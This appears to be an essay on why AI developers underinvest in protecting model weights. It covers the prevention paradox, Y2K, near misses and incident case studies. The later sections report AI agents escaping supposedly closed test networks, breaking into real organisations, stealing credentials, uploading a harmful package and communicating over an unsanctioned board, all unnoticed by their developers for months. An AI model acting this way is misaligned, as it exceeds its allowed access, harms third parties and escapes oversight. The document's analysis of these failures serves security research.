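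People also reacted to floods that happened to others. In towns that stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded area, purchases rose by about a third as much. The increase was the same whether or not the two places had similar histories of flooding, so viewers seem to have responded to the news without considering how far it applied to them. AI developers might likewise tighten their security after a well-publicised break-in at a rival, however different the two companies are, but a hidden theft would not prompt them to do so.

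Many people also go without flood insurance when it is cheap. According to *Adaptation and Adverse Selection in Markets for Natural Disaster Insurance*, fewer than 60% of homeowners in high-risk zones buy it, even though premiums cover only two-thirds of the cost of insuring them. Faulty learning may be one reason, but homeowners may also expect government help after a disaster or be unable to afford the premiums.

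The timing is the most useful part of the flood evidence for weight security, because the argument implies that a developer's security will also rise after it discovers a theft and then decline. A developer that never discovers a theft doesn't get even the temporary improvement.

### Can professional teams do better?

A head of security at an AI company could fairly object that the students were playing for cents and the homeowners were not security specialists. Her team reads intelligence reports, studies break-ins at other companies and plans for attacks it has never suffered. In Hertwig and colleagues' terms, the team decides largely from description. The students who decided from description gave rare events *more* weight than the probabilities justified, so a company that relies on reports of frightening attacks might even spend too much on security.

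This is a good objection to any claim that companies must learn as badly as individuals. *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* includes companies among those that often fail to protect themselves against rare catastrophes, but this is an introductory remark, not a measurement of how companies behave.

Still, the security team often doesn't decide how much to spend. Its chief describes the threat to a board of directors that may have seen only several quiet years and a growing bill. *Cognitive Biases in Cybersecurity Governance* (Barre, Huygh and colleagues, 2025) examines how biases could distort this communication and contribute to underestimating the risk. It proposes ways this could happen but doesn't measure how often it does. The experiment in which people abandoned the certain loss after a few rounds suggests that a board may accept the chief's warning the first year and then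 come to trust its own uneventful record instead.

Managers' incentives can have a similar effect. Jalali cites research in which managers favoured protecting the company in the short term over planning for the long term, partly because they don't expect to stay. An executive may save money on security for three years, then leave before a theft from the second year is discovered in the fifth.

More recent work on security professionals also relies on simulations. Kim, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Risk and Reward in Cybersecurity Investment Decisions*, used a game to identify five areas where poor decisions often contribute to harmful incidents. Games like this let researchers see every attack and decision, which they can't do in a real company. But a game can't reproduce a security department with outside advisers, a board that has to approve the budget and a thief nobody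 ever catches.

The third premise of the argument is that organisations adjust to the losses they see. The experiments support a narrower claim, because they give good reason to expect that mistake only from people who rely on their own experience of rare losses. They also suggest that years of working in security don't correct it. How much the mistake reduces an AI developer's security budget depends on who sets the budget and what information they use. A board that starts from an outside estimate of the threat has some protection against being misled by its own record of few visible losses, while a board that asks each year what the last budget prevented has very little.

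## Why successful prevention looks like wasted money

A board that asks what last year's security budget prevented will rarely get a good answer, even if the spending stopped a theft. The accounts show what was spent, but nobody can point to a theft that didn't happen. People often call this the *prevention paradox*, although the term originally referred to a different idea in medicine.

### Two ideas with the same name

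The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described the original paradox in 1981. *Sick individuals and sick populations* (Rose, 1985) compared preventing disease by protecting the people at highest risk with preventing it by lowering everybody's risk a little. Lowering everybody's risk can prevent more illness, because a large group at low risk may produce more cases than a small group at high risk.

Suppose a town has 90,000 people with a 1% chance of a heart attack and 10,000 people with a 5% chance. The expected number of heart attacks is 900 in the first group and 500 in the second. If eating less salt cut everyone's risk by a tenth, it would prevent 140 heart attacks, but each person in the low-risk group would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of avoiding one as a result. *Prevention, precision prevention and precision medicine* quotes Rose as saying that such a measure "offers little to each participating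 individual". *Combating Disease Mongering* notes that Rose listed poor motivation among the drawbacks of this approach.

In the popular sense, which spread during the COVID-19 pandemic, the paradox is that a successful measure makes the threat look exaggerated. If a lockdown keeps hospitals from filling up, people see the empty beds and ask why they had to stay at home. Some writers call this the preparedness paradox to avoid confusion. This is the sense relevant to the argument's fourth premise, that successful prevention leaves no sign of its value.

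Rose's paradox is less relevant to weight security. Suppose 500 researchers have to use a slow new access system, which lowers the yearly chance of theft from 5% to 3%. If a thief is equally likely to use any of their accounts, the chance that the system stops a theft through any one researcher's account is 1 in 25,000 a year. She may agree that the company needs the system and still resent the ten minutes it takes her every morning. Telling her how much harm it prevents won't change her share of the benefit. The same information could change the mind of a board that doubts there is a threat.

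### A theft that never happened

If 100 developers each buy this system for $50 million a year, then on average 95 would have had no theft that year anyway, three will suffer a theft despite the system, and two will avoid a theft because of it. If each theft would do $10 billion of harm, the developers will together have spent $5 billion to prevent $20 billion of harm.

But the two developers that the system saved don't know who they are. Even if every theft is detected, 97 developers see a $50 million bill and no theft. If all 97 conclude that they would have been fine without the system that year, 95 of them are right, but all 97 would still be wrong to cancel it for the next year.

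A year with no known thefts can mean that the defences worked, or that they failed and nobody noticed. Somebody may still discover an undetected theft later, but a prevented theft leaves at most a record of a blocked attempt. Perfect alarms would therefore reveal every theft, but they still wouldn't show how many thefts the defences had prevented.

The two problems can have exactly the same effect on a board's beliefs. Suppose the board thinks it equally likely that the threat is real, with a 30% yearly chance of theft if the developer has no defences, or imaginary, with no chance at all. This is what it should believe after a quiet year:

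| Defences | Alarms | Chance that the threat is real |
|---|---|---|
| None | Detect every theft | 41% |
| Stop nine thefts in ten | Detect every theft | 49% |
| None | Miss nine thefts in ten | 49% |

A quiet year is a fair reason to worry less in the first row, but almost no reason in the other two, where a quiet year was very likely whether or not the threat was real. A board that cut the budget in response would be dismantling a working defence in the second row, and in the third it would be spending less on a problem it already has.

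People usually judge what prevention achieves by comparing those who had it with those who did not. If 1,000 developers had the access system and 1,000 did not, we would expect 30 thefts in the first group and 50 in the second, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce. But if developers detect only one theft in ten, we would expect to see only 3 and 5, a difference that could easily be luck. Hidden theft therefore also makes this comparison unreliable. There are also far fewer than 1,000 leading developers, so the best evidence comes from other fields, where failures are easier to see.

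### The Year 2000 problem

Many old computer programs stored years as two digits to save memory, so they might read 2000 as 1900. In the late 1990s, governments and companies checked and rewrote millions of lines of code. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) cites estimates that this cost A$12 billion in Australia and as much as US$500 billion worldwide. Very little went wrong when 2000 came, and the worst failure reported in Australia or New Zealand in the first hour was a bus ticket machine that printed the wrong date.

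One interpretation is that the Y2K work succeeded. *Y2K Aftermath: Crisis Averted*, the final report of the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, calls the result remarkable for a country with a quarter of the world's computer assets. Quiggin, an Australian economist who had been sceptical before the date, concludes that most of the money was wasted. He thinks most organisations should have fixed systems only after they failed, except for a few critical ones that had to run without interruption.

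His best evidence comes from countries that did less to prepare. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated with months to go that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. In September 1999, the Senate committee warned of possible breakdowns in China, Russia and Italy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds*. The US and Australian governments planned to withdraw all but essential embassy staff from some unprepared countries. Those countries also had few problems, as did schools and small businesses that had done little.

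Defenders of the spending had several answers:

- The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) argued that the Italian and Spanish governments were less public about their work but did not ignore the problem, and neither did their large companies. Countries that started early had paid more and then helped the others.
- The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which the World Bank funded, described joint work with officials and companies in more than 170 countries.
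- Senator Bob Bennett, who chaired the committee, said that people abroad had more failures than the press reported but were too embarrassed to talk about them, according to the Deseret News.
- The bug did cause some real trouble. It disabled an American spy satellite for a few days, The Irish Times' *An epic global disaster that failed to materialise* reports, and Rankin, in *Rankin On Thursday*, says The Gambia had major problems on the night.

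Quiggin replies that Italy could not have escaped by borrowing American work if the danger lay in vast numbers of devices that somebody had to check individually. If borrowing was enough, Australia should have done it too. He also rejects the idea that less advanced countries had less to fear, since the bug was supposed to be worst in old machines.

Both sides could cite the same fact. In surveys before the date, over 70% of companies said they had already had failures from the bug, mostly without the public noticing. This shows that the bug was real, but also that companies could usually repair the damage quickly once it appeared.

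The comparison with Italy mainly measures how much thorough preparation achieved beyond selective preparation. Italy did fix critical systems, and a software company that corrected a program for American customers had corrected it for Italian ones too. The added benefit of thorough preparation seems to have been small. This is good evidence that much of the checking of lifts and fax machines was wasted, but much weaker evidence that banks could have left their old payroll and accounting programs alone.

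Quiggin's other argument doesn't depend on hindsight. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, so their accounting systems had to handle 2000 dates early. The consulting firm Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would occur in 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Nobody reported a failure of a critical system in 1999, so by that ratio there would be none in 2000 either. The lack of reported failures couldn't support so precise a forecast, particularly for systems that had no financial year, but people could have used it to test the threat before spending the last of the money.

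Informed people disagreed about whether the money spent on preventing Year 2000 computer failures was wasted, even though this was easier to judge than spending on weight security. The Year 2000 problem had a fixed date, people would usually have noticed a failure, and they could compare the results with those in dozens of less prepared countries.

### Voters who reward the rescue

One obstacle to prevention is that when it works, nothing visible happens. Another is that people may give more credit for help after a disaster than for preventing it. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending with the results of five US presidential elections, from 1988 to 2004, in about 3,100 counties. It follows each county over time and allows for national swings, so permanent differences between counties don't distort the result.

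When disaster relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, at a cost of roughly $27,000 per extra vote. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control, had no detectable effect on the vote.

Yet preparedness was a good investment. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on it prevented about $7 of damage within one four-year election cycle and about $15 in all. That is an average, and an additional dollar might prevent less if the government had already funded the most urgent projects. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent nearly 16 times as much on relief (about $3.05 billion a year) as on preparedness ($195 million a year).

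Healy and Malhotra mention that voters may ignore prevention because they can't see what it prevents, but they couldn't test this directly, and some of their results suggest a different explanation. Voters rewarded relief only when it went directly to individuals, such as farmers who had lost crops. They gave no detectable credit for clearing debris, although anyone can see whether a road is clear. That looks more like Rose's paradox, in which people undervalue a measure because their own share of the benefit is small. Direct payments for preparedness didn't win votes either, but they made up only 0.4% of preparedness spending, too little for a firm conclusion.

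Voters do support some preventive measures. Healy and Malhotra give the example of airport security after September 11, 2001. Passengers see it every time they fly. A visible measure can be popular even when people can't see its effect, so guards at a data centre door may be easier to defend in a budget meeting than a limit on outgoing data.

Support for prevention can fade quickly. In late 2006, about a year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees and other flood defences among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there called hurricane protection their top concern. The difference between the questions exaggerates the fall, but flood insurance also declines after a flood.

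Better information might do more than experience of a disaster to persuade people to pay for prevention. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes research suggesting that people oppose preparedness spending because they know little about its advantages over relief, not because they haven't lived through a disaster. If boards behave like voters, an AI developer's board could understand what a security measure is worth without the developer having suffered a theft.

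### Factories that reward the rescue

Companies can have the same preference for rescues. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems That Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) draws on more than a dozen detailed case studies in industries from semiconductors to oil. The title comes from an engineer at a car company. Another interviewee, a project leader, said he owed his career to rescuing troubled programmes.

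They explain the pattern with the *capability trap*. Employees can spend an hour on production or on improvement, which includes maintenance and training. If a factory skips maintenance, output rises at once because the machines keep running. Months later the machines start to break down, and repairs leave employees even less time for maintenance, so they fall further behind.

Managers who press for more output can easily misjudge why it rose. Suppose they get the equivalent of six extra hours of work per employee per week, two from shorter breaks and four from skipped training and maintenance. Managers who can't see the skipped work will credit all six hours to greater effort, three times the true amount, and press harder next time. An AI developer that launches a model on time because a team skipped its access reviews could make the same mistake.

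At the chemical company Du Pont, the value of prevention did become visible. In 1991 it found that it spent 10% to 30% more on maintenance than the industry's best companies, yet its plants ran 10% to 15% less of the time. A team built a game in which employees ran a simulated plant and could watch the results of skipping maintenance within hours. By the end of 1993 some plants had put the lessons into practice, and Repenning and Sterman compare them with 23 similar plants that had not:

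| | Plants with the programme | Plants without it |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in time between pump failures, per doubling of operating experience | 12% | 5% |
| Change in direct maintenance costs | Down 20% | Up 7% |

Plants that adopted the programme early may have had keener managers, which could explain part of the gap. Still, without the other 23 plants, nobody would have known that costs might have risen by 7%.

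A member of the team also said that as soon as problems declined, the company would take people off the programme and the problems would return. Du Pont cut staff soon afterward, which weakened the programme, but the cuts were company-wide and may have had nothing to do with the programme's success.

Prevention can look wasteful at first because its costs appear in the accounts before its benefits do. At a BP refinery in Lima, Ohio, which used the same game, maintenance costs rose 30% in the first six months. Pump failures fell from more than 640 in 1991 to 131 in 1998. Anyone judging the work after six months would have seen only the extra cost, but the refinery's managers kept going because the game had prepared them for it.

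A developer that neglects its access controls may never learn that anything is wrong, whereas the managers of a factory that neglects its pumps will eventually find out when the pumps break.

### Luck that looks like safety

People can also misread a good outcome that was due to luck. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, studied *near misses*, events in which only luck prevented a failure. They asked students and people working for NASA to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager with the near miss about as highly as the successful one and much higher than the one who failed, although the near miss and the failure differed only by luck.

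In another experiment, two groups read the same data about how often a failure occurred, and one group also read about earlier near misses. The group that knew about the near misses was more inclined to take the risk. The danger felt smaller to them, though they hadn't necessarily calculated a lower probability of failure.

The effect depends on how people interpret the near miss. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied this in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, using situations such as an approaching hurricane and an oil rig in the path of a storm. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur then took more risk, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more inclined to take precautions.

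Suppose a developer finds that a copy of its weights sat on a public server for a week, and the logs show no download. One manager concludes that the company's systems worked, and another that the company was lucky. Dillon and Tinsley's results suggest that people are more inclined to draw the first conclusion, and a manager can do so even after reading the logs honestly.

It may not even have been a near miss, since the logs could have failed to record a download. The developer knows only that it found no sign of theft, whereas people in the experiments knew that the disaster hadn't happened.

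### When the threat really was exaggerated

One objection is that some threats lead to no incidents because they were never serious, so the prevention paradox can become an excuse for any security budget. If people treat a theft as evidence that the developer needs more security, and a year without one as evidence that its security is working, no result could count against the spending.

Quiggin thinks this happened with the Year 2000 problem. An official who recommended waiting for failures would have gained little from being right and risked the blame for any breakdown, while one who recommended checking everything was safe because he could credit the checks for a quiet New Year. Wasteful spending survived because it was hard to see what prevention achieved. The same difficulty threatens useful spending when the person deciding is responsible for the bill and nobody expects to be blamed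 for a failure.

The objection is right that a quiet outcome can't justify what a developer spent. But the fourth premise needs only the claim that a quiet outcome can't show the money was wasted, which is also true. Deciding whether the spending was justified takes other evidence, like the early financial years of 1999 or the 23 plants without Du Pont's programme. An AI developer could look at what happened to similar companies that lacked a security measure, or test whether the measure stops a skilled tester who tries to get past it. Before the year begins, it could also write down what finding would persuade it to drop the measure. If its security chief can't name one, the board has good reason to be suspicious, even if the threat is real.

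## What AI developers have discovered late, and who discovered it

There is very little public evidence about the theft of model weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists no confirmed case up to December 2025, and none of the later incidents described below involved a confirmed theft.

In April 2026, a letter published by US Senator Banks's office (2026) asked AI companies whether they believed they could robustly secure their weights. On 30 September, Representative Ro Khanna wrote to five companies to ask about all known attempts to steal weights. Full answers to Khanna could reveal blocked attempts and thefts that companies have not disclosed. But a company can report only the attempts it knows about, so the one with the worst monitoring might report the fewest, even if it answers honestly.

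Other kinds of unauthorised activity at AI companies are better documented than weight theft. These cases show how quickly companies notice when someone, or one of their own AI models, does something forbidden, but not how often thieves take weights.

| Incident | Began | Discovered | Who noticed first | Became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer's copying of files at Google | May 2022 | December 2023 | Google | March 2024 |
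| Intrusion into an internal OpenAI forum | Early 2023 | By April 2023 | Unclear | July 2024 |
| Theft of an access key from METR, which tests AI models | March 2026 | About three weeks later | METR | August 2026 |
| Break-ins by Anthropic's models at three organisations | April 2026 | 24 July 2026 | Anthropic | 30 July 2026 |
| Attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | By 16 July 2026 | Hugging Face | 16 July 2026 |
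| Hidden recorder at OpenAI | About 28 September 2026 (alleged) | 30 September 2026 | OpenAI | 13 October 2026 |
| Entry by the start-up Cathedral into Anthropic's business systems | By early October 2026 | Partly before Cathedral reported it | Anthropic | 26 October 2026 |

The delays range from a few days to 19 months. Like Mandiant's surveys, the table includes only what somebody eventually discovered, so it can't show how likely detection is.

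### Nineteen months at Google

Google hired the software engineer Linwei Ding in 2019. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* (2024), he had access to confidential information about the company's supercomputing data centres and allegedly uploaded hundreds of files. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* adds that he was secretly working for two Chinese technology companies at the time. A jury later convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets (US Department of Justice, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*).

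Prosecutors dated most of the copying to between May 2022 and May 2023. According to the indictment, Google noticed another upload in early December 2023 and questioned Ding, who told an investigator that he wanted evidence of his work. At the end of the month, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up. It then searched records of his earlier activity and found the copying.

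Google discovered Ding's first uploads about 19 months after he made them, and seven months after the main period of copying had ended. It could do so because it still had the records, which many organisations would have deleted after 90 days. But it might not have searched them if Ding had not attended the investors' conference. He took documents about data centres, not weights, but a developer would have the same difficulty detecting theft by an employee whose job includes handling weights.

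OpenAI knew about the intrusion for over a year before it was in the news. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into an internal forum in early 2023 and taken details of staff discussions about the company's technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told employees in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. Other developers could not learn from the intrusion until the newspaper reported it.

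### A theft without a bill

METR is a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and some developers let it use models they haven't released. In March 2026, attackers stole one of its API keys, a secret code that lets software use a company's models and identifies the account to charge. The stolen key worked only for publicly available models. The attackers used it for three weeks, and METR (2026) values their usage at about $600,000.

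METR explains why nobody noticed such heavy use. Its experiments use a lot of computing, and its staff were used to error messages about usage limits, many of them spurious. An internal dashboard didn't show everyone the requests that had hit those limits. The developer had also given METR the credits for free, so spending had no natural limit. Staff eventually recognised that the increase wasn't part of an evaluation and traced it to one researcher's machine.

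The last reason is the most relevant to model weights. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* notes that the $600,000 was the commercial value of the credits, not a direct financial loss. METR's visible loss was therefore close to zero. A paying customer would probably have discovered the theft by the next invoice. Like METR, a developer whose weights have been copied gets no bill, because the thief pays for the computing.

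In a second incident, outsiders warned METR. In early May, somebody tipped METR off that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps for access to the most advanced models. Around the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a way to query a database of unpublished test results, including some sensitive ones that were there by mistake. An independent security researcher found the flaw and reported it.

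The attackers had already probed that part of the system in passing before METR knew about them. METR learned from the tip-off that somebody was attacking, but not where it was vulnerable. It switched off nearly all its public services, then a few days later turned the vulnerable one back on without noticing the flaw. The attackers didn't return to it, and METR found no sign that they had reached private data.

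### The recorder in the conference room

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI employees found an audio recorder hidden behind a television in a conference room where executives met each other and government officials. CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices* reports that the company later concluded somebody had installed it about two days earlier.

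OpenAI used its own AI models to help identify a suspect, an engineer named Abdulrahman Alfozan who had joined in July 2025. The conference room had no camera when someone placed the recorder there, but cameras elsewhere had filmed him near the room nearly a dozen times in September, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The company then put a camera in the room. Prosecutors allege that on 5 October the new camera filmed him looking behind the television, and that security staff found a similar device the same day in a bag he had left in another room.

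The FBI arrested Alfozan on 9 October, nine days after the discovery. Four days later, the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) announced that he had been charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. OpenAI, which had fired him, said it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

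At that point the case looked like a success for OpenAI's security. The company had found the device within days, and its investigators had recovered no files from the memory card, as the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* reported.

Prosecutors later described a longer period of recording. In a court filing reported in Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026), they wrote that Alfozan's personal computer held hundreds of audio files, including dozens of meetings or conversations at OpenAI "throughout September 2026", many about possible trade secrets. Prosecutors also alleged that he had made transcripts and uploaded some of the recordings to an online storage service.

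If the recordings do run through September, a device installed on about the 28th can't have made most of them. Whoever installed it, or someone else, must have made the earlier ones another way. The recording would then have gone unnoticed for about four weeks, although the device itself went unnoticed for only two days.

The difference also shows how much an investigation's findings can depend on where the evidence is. OpenAI could search its offices, its camera footage and the recorder itself, but the files were on a personal computer, which a company can't normally search without the owner's consent. Without a criminal investigation, OpenAI would have known about an empty memory card but perhaps not the dozens of recordings.

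Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. His lawyers deny that he stole trade secrets for Saudi Arabia, where he was born, or that he has any special or covert ties to its government. Prosecutors pointed to his frequent contact with people connected to the government. Metz and Mekelburg report in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail* that prosecutors also said a member of the royal family had been trying to recruit him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia. He and his family had one-way tickets there for 12 October. The defence replied that he had booked the trip in advance, that his wife's permission to stay in the United States was running out, and that he was about to start parental leave.

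A judge refused the engineer bail on 19 October but granted it in November. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*, citing The New York Times, reports that prosecutors had by then said they knew of no evidence that the engineer was a spy, a foreign agent or a thief of trade secrets. The judge said "there is no spy story that we are talking about right now" and set bond at $1 million.

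At the same hearing, a prosecutor said that investigators had found 540 recordings on one device, dozens of them from OpenAI meetings, and trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer. The indictment covers only the interception of conversations. To establish trade-secret theft, prosecutors would have to prove separately that he stole the material to benefit someone else, not just that he had it. The court set the trial for 20 January 2027, though the defence planned to ask for more time.

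For judging OpenAI's security, it matters less whether a foreign state was involved than when the recording began, and the trial may settle that.

### A partial alarm at Anthropic

Anthropic pays outside researchers who report flaws in its systems. One participant was Cathedral, a start-up that sells offensive and defensive hacking services to the US government and military. After its staff failed for several days to break in, Cathedral turned to AI agents, which carry out a series of actions on their own. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that the agents found a way in through business software made by other companies in less than 12 hours.

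The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary information and internal messages. Anthropic said that Cathedral had reached a "limited set" of sales, personnel and computing systems, but not source code or model weights. It also told The Washington Post that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had shut off the access the same day.

Anthropic responded quickly, whereas CISA's red team had to tell the federal agency about the break-in after five months. One alarm was enough to shut Cathedral out, since Anthropic could close the access without having seen every step. But finding out everything an intruder read requires a record of all the activity, and Anthropic claimed only that its monitoring had flagged "some" of it.

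The two companies disagree about what happened next. Inc. Russia, summarising the newspaper's report, writes that Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to a minimum. If Anthropic is right, it presumably has records of activity that Cathedral left out, which would suggest it can reconstruct an attack. Neither company is neutral, because Cathedral sells security and Anthropic was preparing to go public.

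Alex Stamos, head of information security at another AI company, Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's findings and called them serious. *Стартъп на бивши служители на Мъск проби защитата на Anthropic*, in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, adds that Anthropic had no evidence that anyone else had used the same flaws.

Cathedral also intended to report what it found, so it had less reason than a spy to stay hidden. Agents that find a way in within 12 hours may be easier to detect than an intruder who takes six months. Anthropic's success against Cathedral is therefore better evidence about its defences against fast attackers than about its defences against patient ones.

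### What Anthropic found when it looked

In July 2026, Hugging Face noticed an attack by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did. The agents attacked from 11 to 13 July, during a test of their hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to its technical report, OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

METR later sent a team to OpenAI for six days to investigate the agents' activity. According to a summary by Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, the team found that roughly 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files through an unsanctioned message board, though OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

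OpenAI's announcement on 21 July led Anthropic to begin a *look-back review* two days later, searching its old records for intrusions that had raised no alarm at the time. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. The models were supposed to attack imaginary companies on a closed network, but because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, which ran some of the tests, the network was not closed.

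Anthropic's search found all three incidents by the end of its second day. In six runs, or about one in 23,500, Claude had got out onto the internet, and the models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest cases dated from April, so evidence of them had been in Anthropic's records for about three months before the search found it.

The difficulty of finding the evidence doesn't fully explain those three months. Anthropic acknowledges that it and Irregular could have monitored the tests as they ran or reviewed the logs more thoroughly. Both companies believed the models had no internet access, and a developer that believes access is blocked has little reason to check for it.

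Anthropic then tried to contact the organisations its models had broken into and reached two. Neither had detected the activity, although the models had used only basic methods. In one of the three incidents, Claude had extracted passwords and similar credentials and accessed several hundred rows of a working database.

These cases are unusual because the attacker kept full records and told the victims, so we know that both organisations Anthropic reached had missed a real intrusion. Two cases are too few to estimate how often organisations miss intrusions. If each had a 50% chance of noticing, there would still be a 25% chance that both would miss it.

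Part of one attack did set off a quick response. Claude had uploaded a harmful program to PyPI, a public library of software, and PyPI's automatic checks removed it after about an hour. By then, 15 systems had run it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's systems. Removing the program didn't undo what it had already done or alert Anthropic.

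These incidents are only limited evidence about the security of weights. Anthropic ran the tests on separate machines with no access to its sensitive internal systems, and it may watch its weight stores far more closely than it watched the tests. The incidents are evidence of how a developer supervises a part of its network that it believes to be safe, which is where a forgotten copy of the weights would be.

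### How the count grew

Anthropic knew of no such incidents before the review, but a few days later it knew of three, all of which had already happened. The number known at OpenAI grew even more over the summer, partly because of its own review and partly because outsiders were also searching.

In September, researchers Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Sydney Von Arx reported that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, another public software library, in May. Willison (2026) notes that they had also worked on the previous week's report about agents using abandoned wikis. The RubyGems attack happened about two months before the one on Hugging Face but became public about two months after it.

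Researchers at the AI research firm Transluce found signs that OpenAI's agents had tried and failed to hack the US Department of Education's website to gather data. According to The New York Times, as quoted in the newsletter thezvi, agents had also used login details they found online to take data from the Census Bureau's website, and had shared public data from the Securities and Exchange Commission on an online forum. Security researchers and a person familiar with the episodes told the newspaper that OpenAI had not known about them at the time. OpenAI confirmed the Census Bureau and Securities and Exchange Commission incidents and was still investigating the Department of Education one. Agents had also got into data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

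By late September, OpenAI had notified dozens of outside organisations. It began with those where its models might have bypassed security controls or disrupted a service, or where misbehaving models had caused other harm. Axios, quoted in thezvi, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were together examining tens of thousands of possible incidents.

That last figure doesn't mean there were tens of thousands of break-ins, because a possible incident may turn out to be nothing, and some of the confirmed ones were minor. The newsletter's author dismisses the episode with the Securities and Exchange Commission because the data was already public. What was counted also changed over time, from successful break-ins in the first reports to a much wider range of misbehaviour in OpenAI's later notices.

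Some of the growth may also be real. Agents were becoming more capable and companies were running more of them, so there may have been more incidents in July than in April. But this can't explain the cases from April and May that came to light in July and September, which were found only because somebody looked.

The public count also depends on what companies choose to disclose. Google knew in July that its Gemini models had broken into real companies' systems, but it said nothing publicly until The Wall Street Journal asked. It explained that the models had caused no harm and had stopped as soon as they determined that a target was real. OpenAI lets each affected organisation decide whether and when to make an incident public. An outsider's list will therefore stay shorter than OpenAI's own, which may also be incomplete.

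The searches so far have covered what AI models did to other organisations, and no developer has announced a comparable search of its old records for thefts of weights. Such a search would probably be harder, because Anthropic had a transcript of every action its models took, but a developer would have no such transcript of a spy's actions.

### What "no sign of theft" is worth

Several of the companies involved have said that nobody took their weights, or that they have seen no sign of theft. These statements, like a year with no detected thefts, are reassuring only to the extent that a theft would likely have left signs.

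If there is a 10% chance that a particular intruder copied the weights, a search of the records that finds nothing lowers that chance. It falls to about 1% if the records would show copying 90% of the time, but only to about 7% if they would show it 30% of the time. In both cases, the developer could truthfully say that it found no evidence of copying.

A company can help outsiders judge such a statement by explaining what a theft would have involved. METR did this for the sensitive test results in its exposed database. To get them, an attacker would have had to find the flaw, exploit it, pick out the sensitive material and download it without causing any error messages. METR considered this sequence highly unlikely, and its logs showed no indication of it.

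OpenAI's statement about the recorder case was much shorter and came while the FBI was still investigating. It could be entirely correct, since a hidden microphone can't copy terabytes of data and prosecutors haven't alleged that Alfozan took any weights. But OpenAI didn't say which records it had checked or how far back they went, so an outsider can't tell whether the true figure is closer to the 1% or the 7%.

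## Whether the bias really runs toward too little security

Many people's experience at work suggests a bias toward too much security. Employers make them change passwords that nobody has guessed and repeat the same training every year, and they seldom drop such rules. If security measures accumulate by default at an AI developer too, it could end up with too much security.

### Why security rules accumulate

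*Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) gives a logical reason for the pile-up. If a thief guesses a password of twelve random characters, that refutes the claim that such passwords are enough to keep thieves from guessing their way into an account. But to refute the claim that an account needs at least twelve characters to be safe, somebody would have to show that no thief will ever guess some shorter password, which nobody can observe. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, used a six-letter password at a large online shop for fifteen years without incident, but this doesn't refute the second claim, because a thief might guess it tomorrow.

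Evidence can therefore show that an organisation needs another security measure, but not that it could do without one it already has. To refute the claim that model weights are safe only on an isolated network, for example, we would need to find a developer that has no such network and will never have its weights stolen.

A more careful security officer might claim only that a measure makes the weights safer. We could test this by comparing companies that have the measure with companies that don't. If the first group suffers fewer thefts, the officer is right. But if both groups do equally well, she can still say the measure helps only in an emergency. Herley's example is lifeboats, which make no difference to a voyage unless the ship sinks. The attack may also be too rare for the comparison to show a difference. If one user in a million falls victim each year, a fair test needs millions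 of users and several years.

The rules can even become impossible to follow. A different password for every account is enough to stop a thief who steals one password from entering the other accounts. If security experts treat it as a requirement, someone with 100 accounts and fairly strong random passwords has to memorise 4,525 random bits, which is like learning 1,362 digits of pi. About 4,000 of those bits are the passwords, and the rest record which password belongs to which account.

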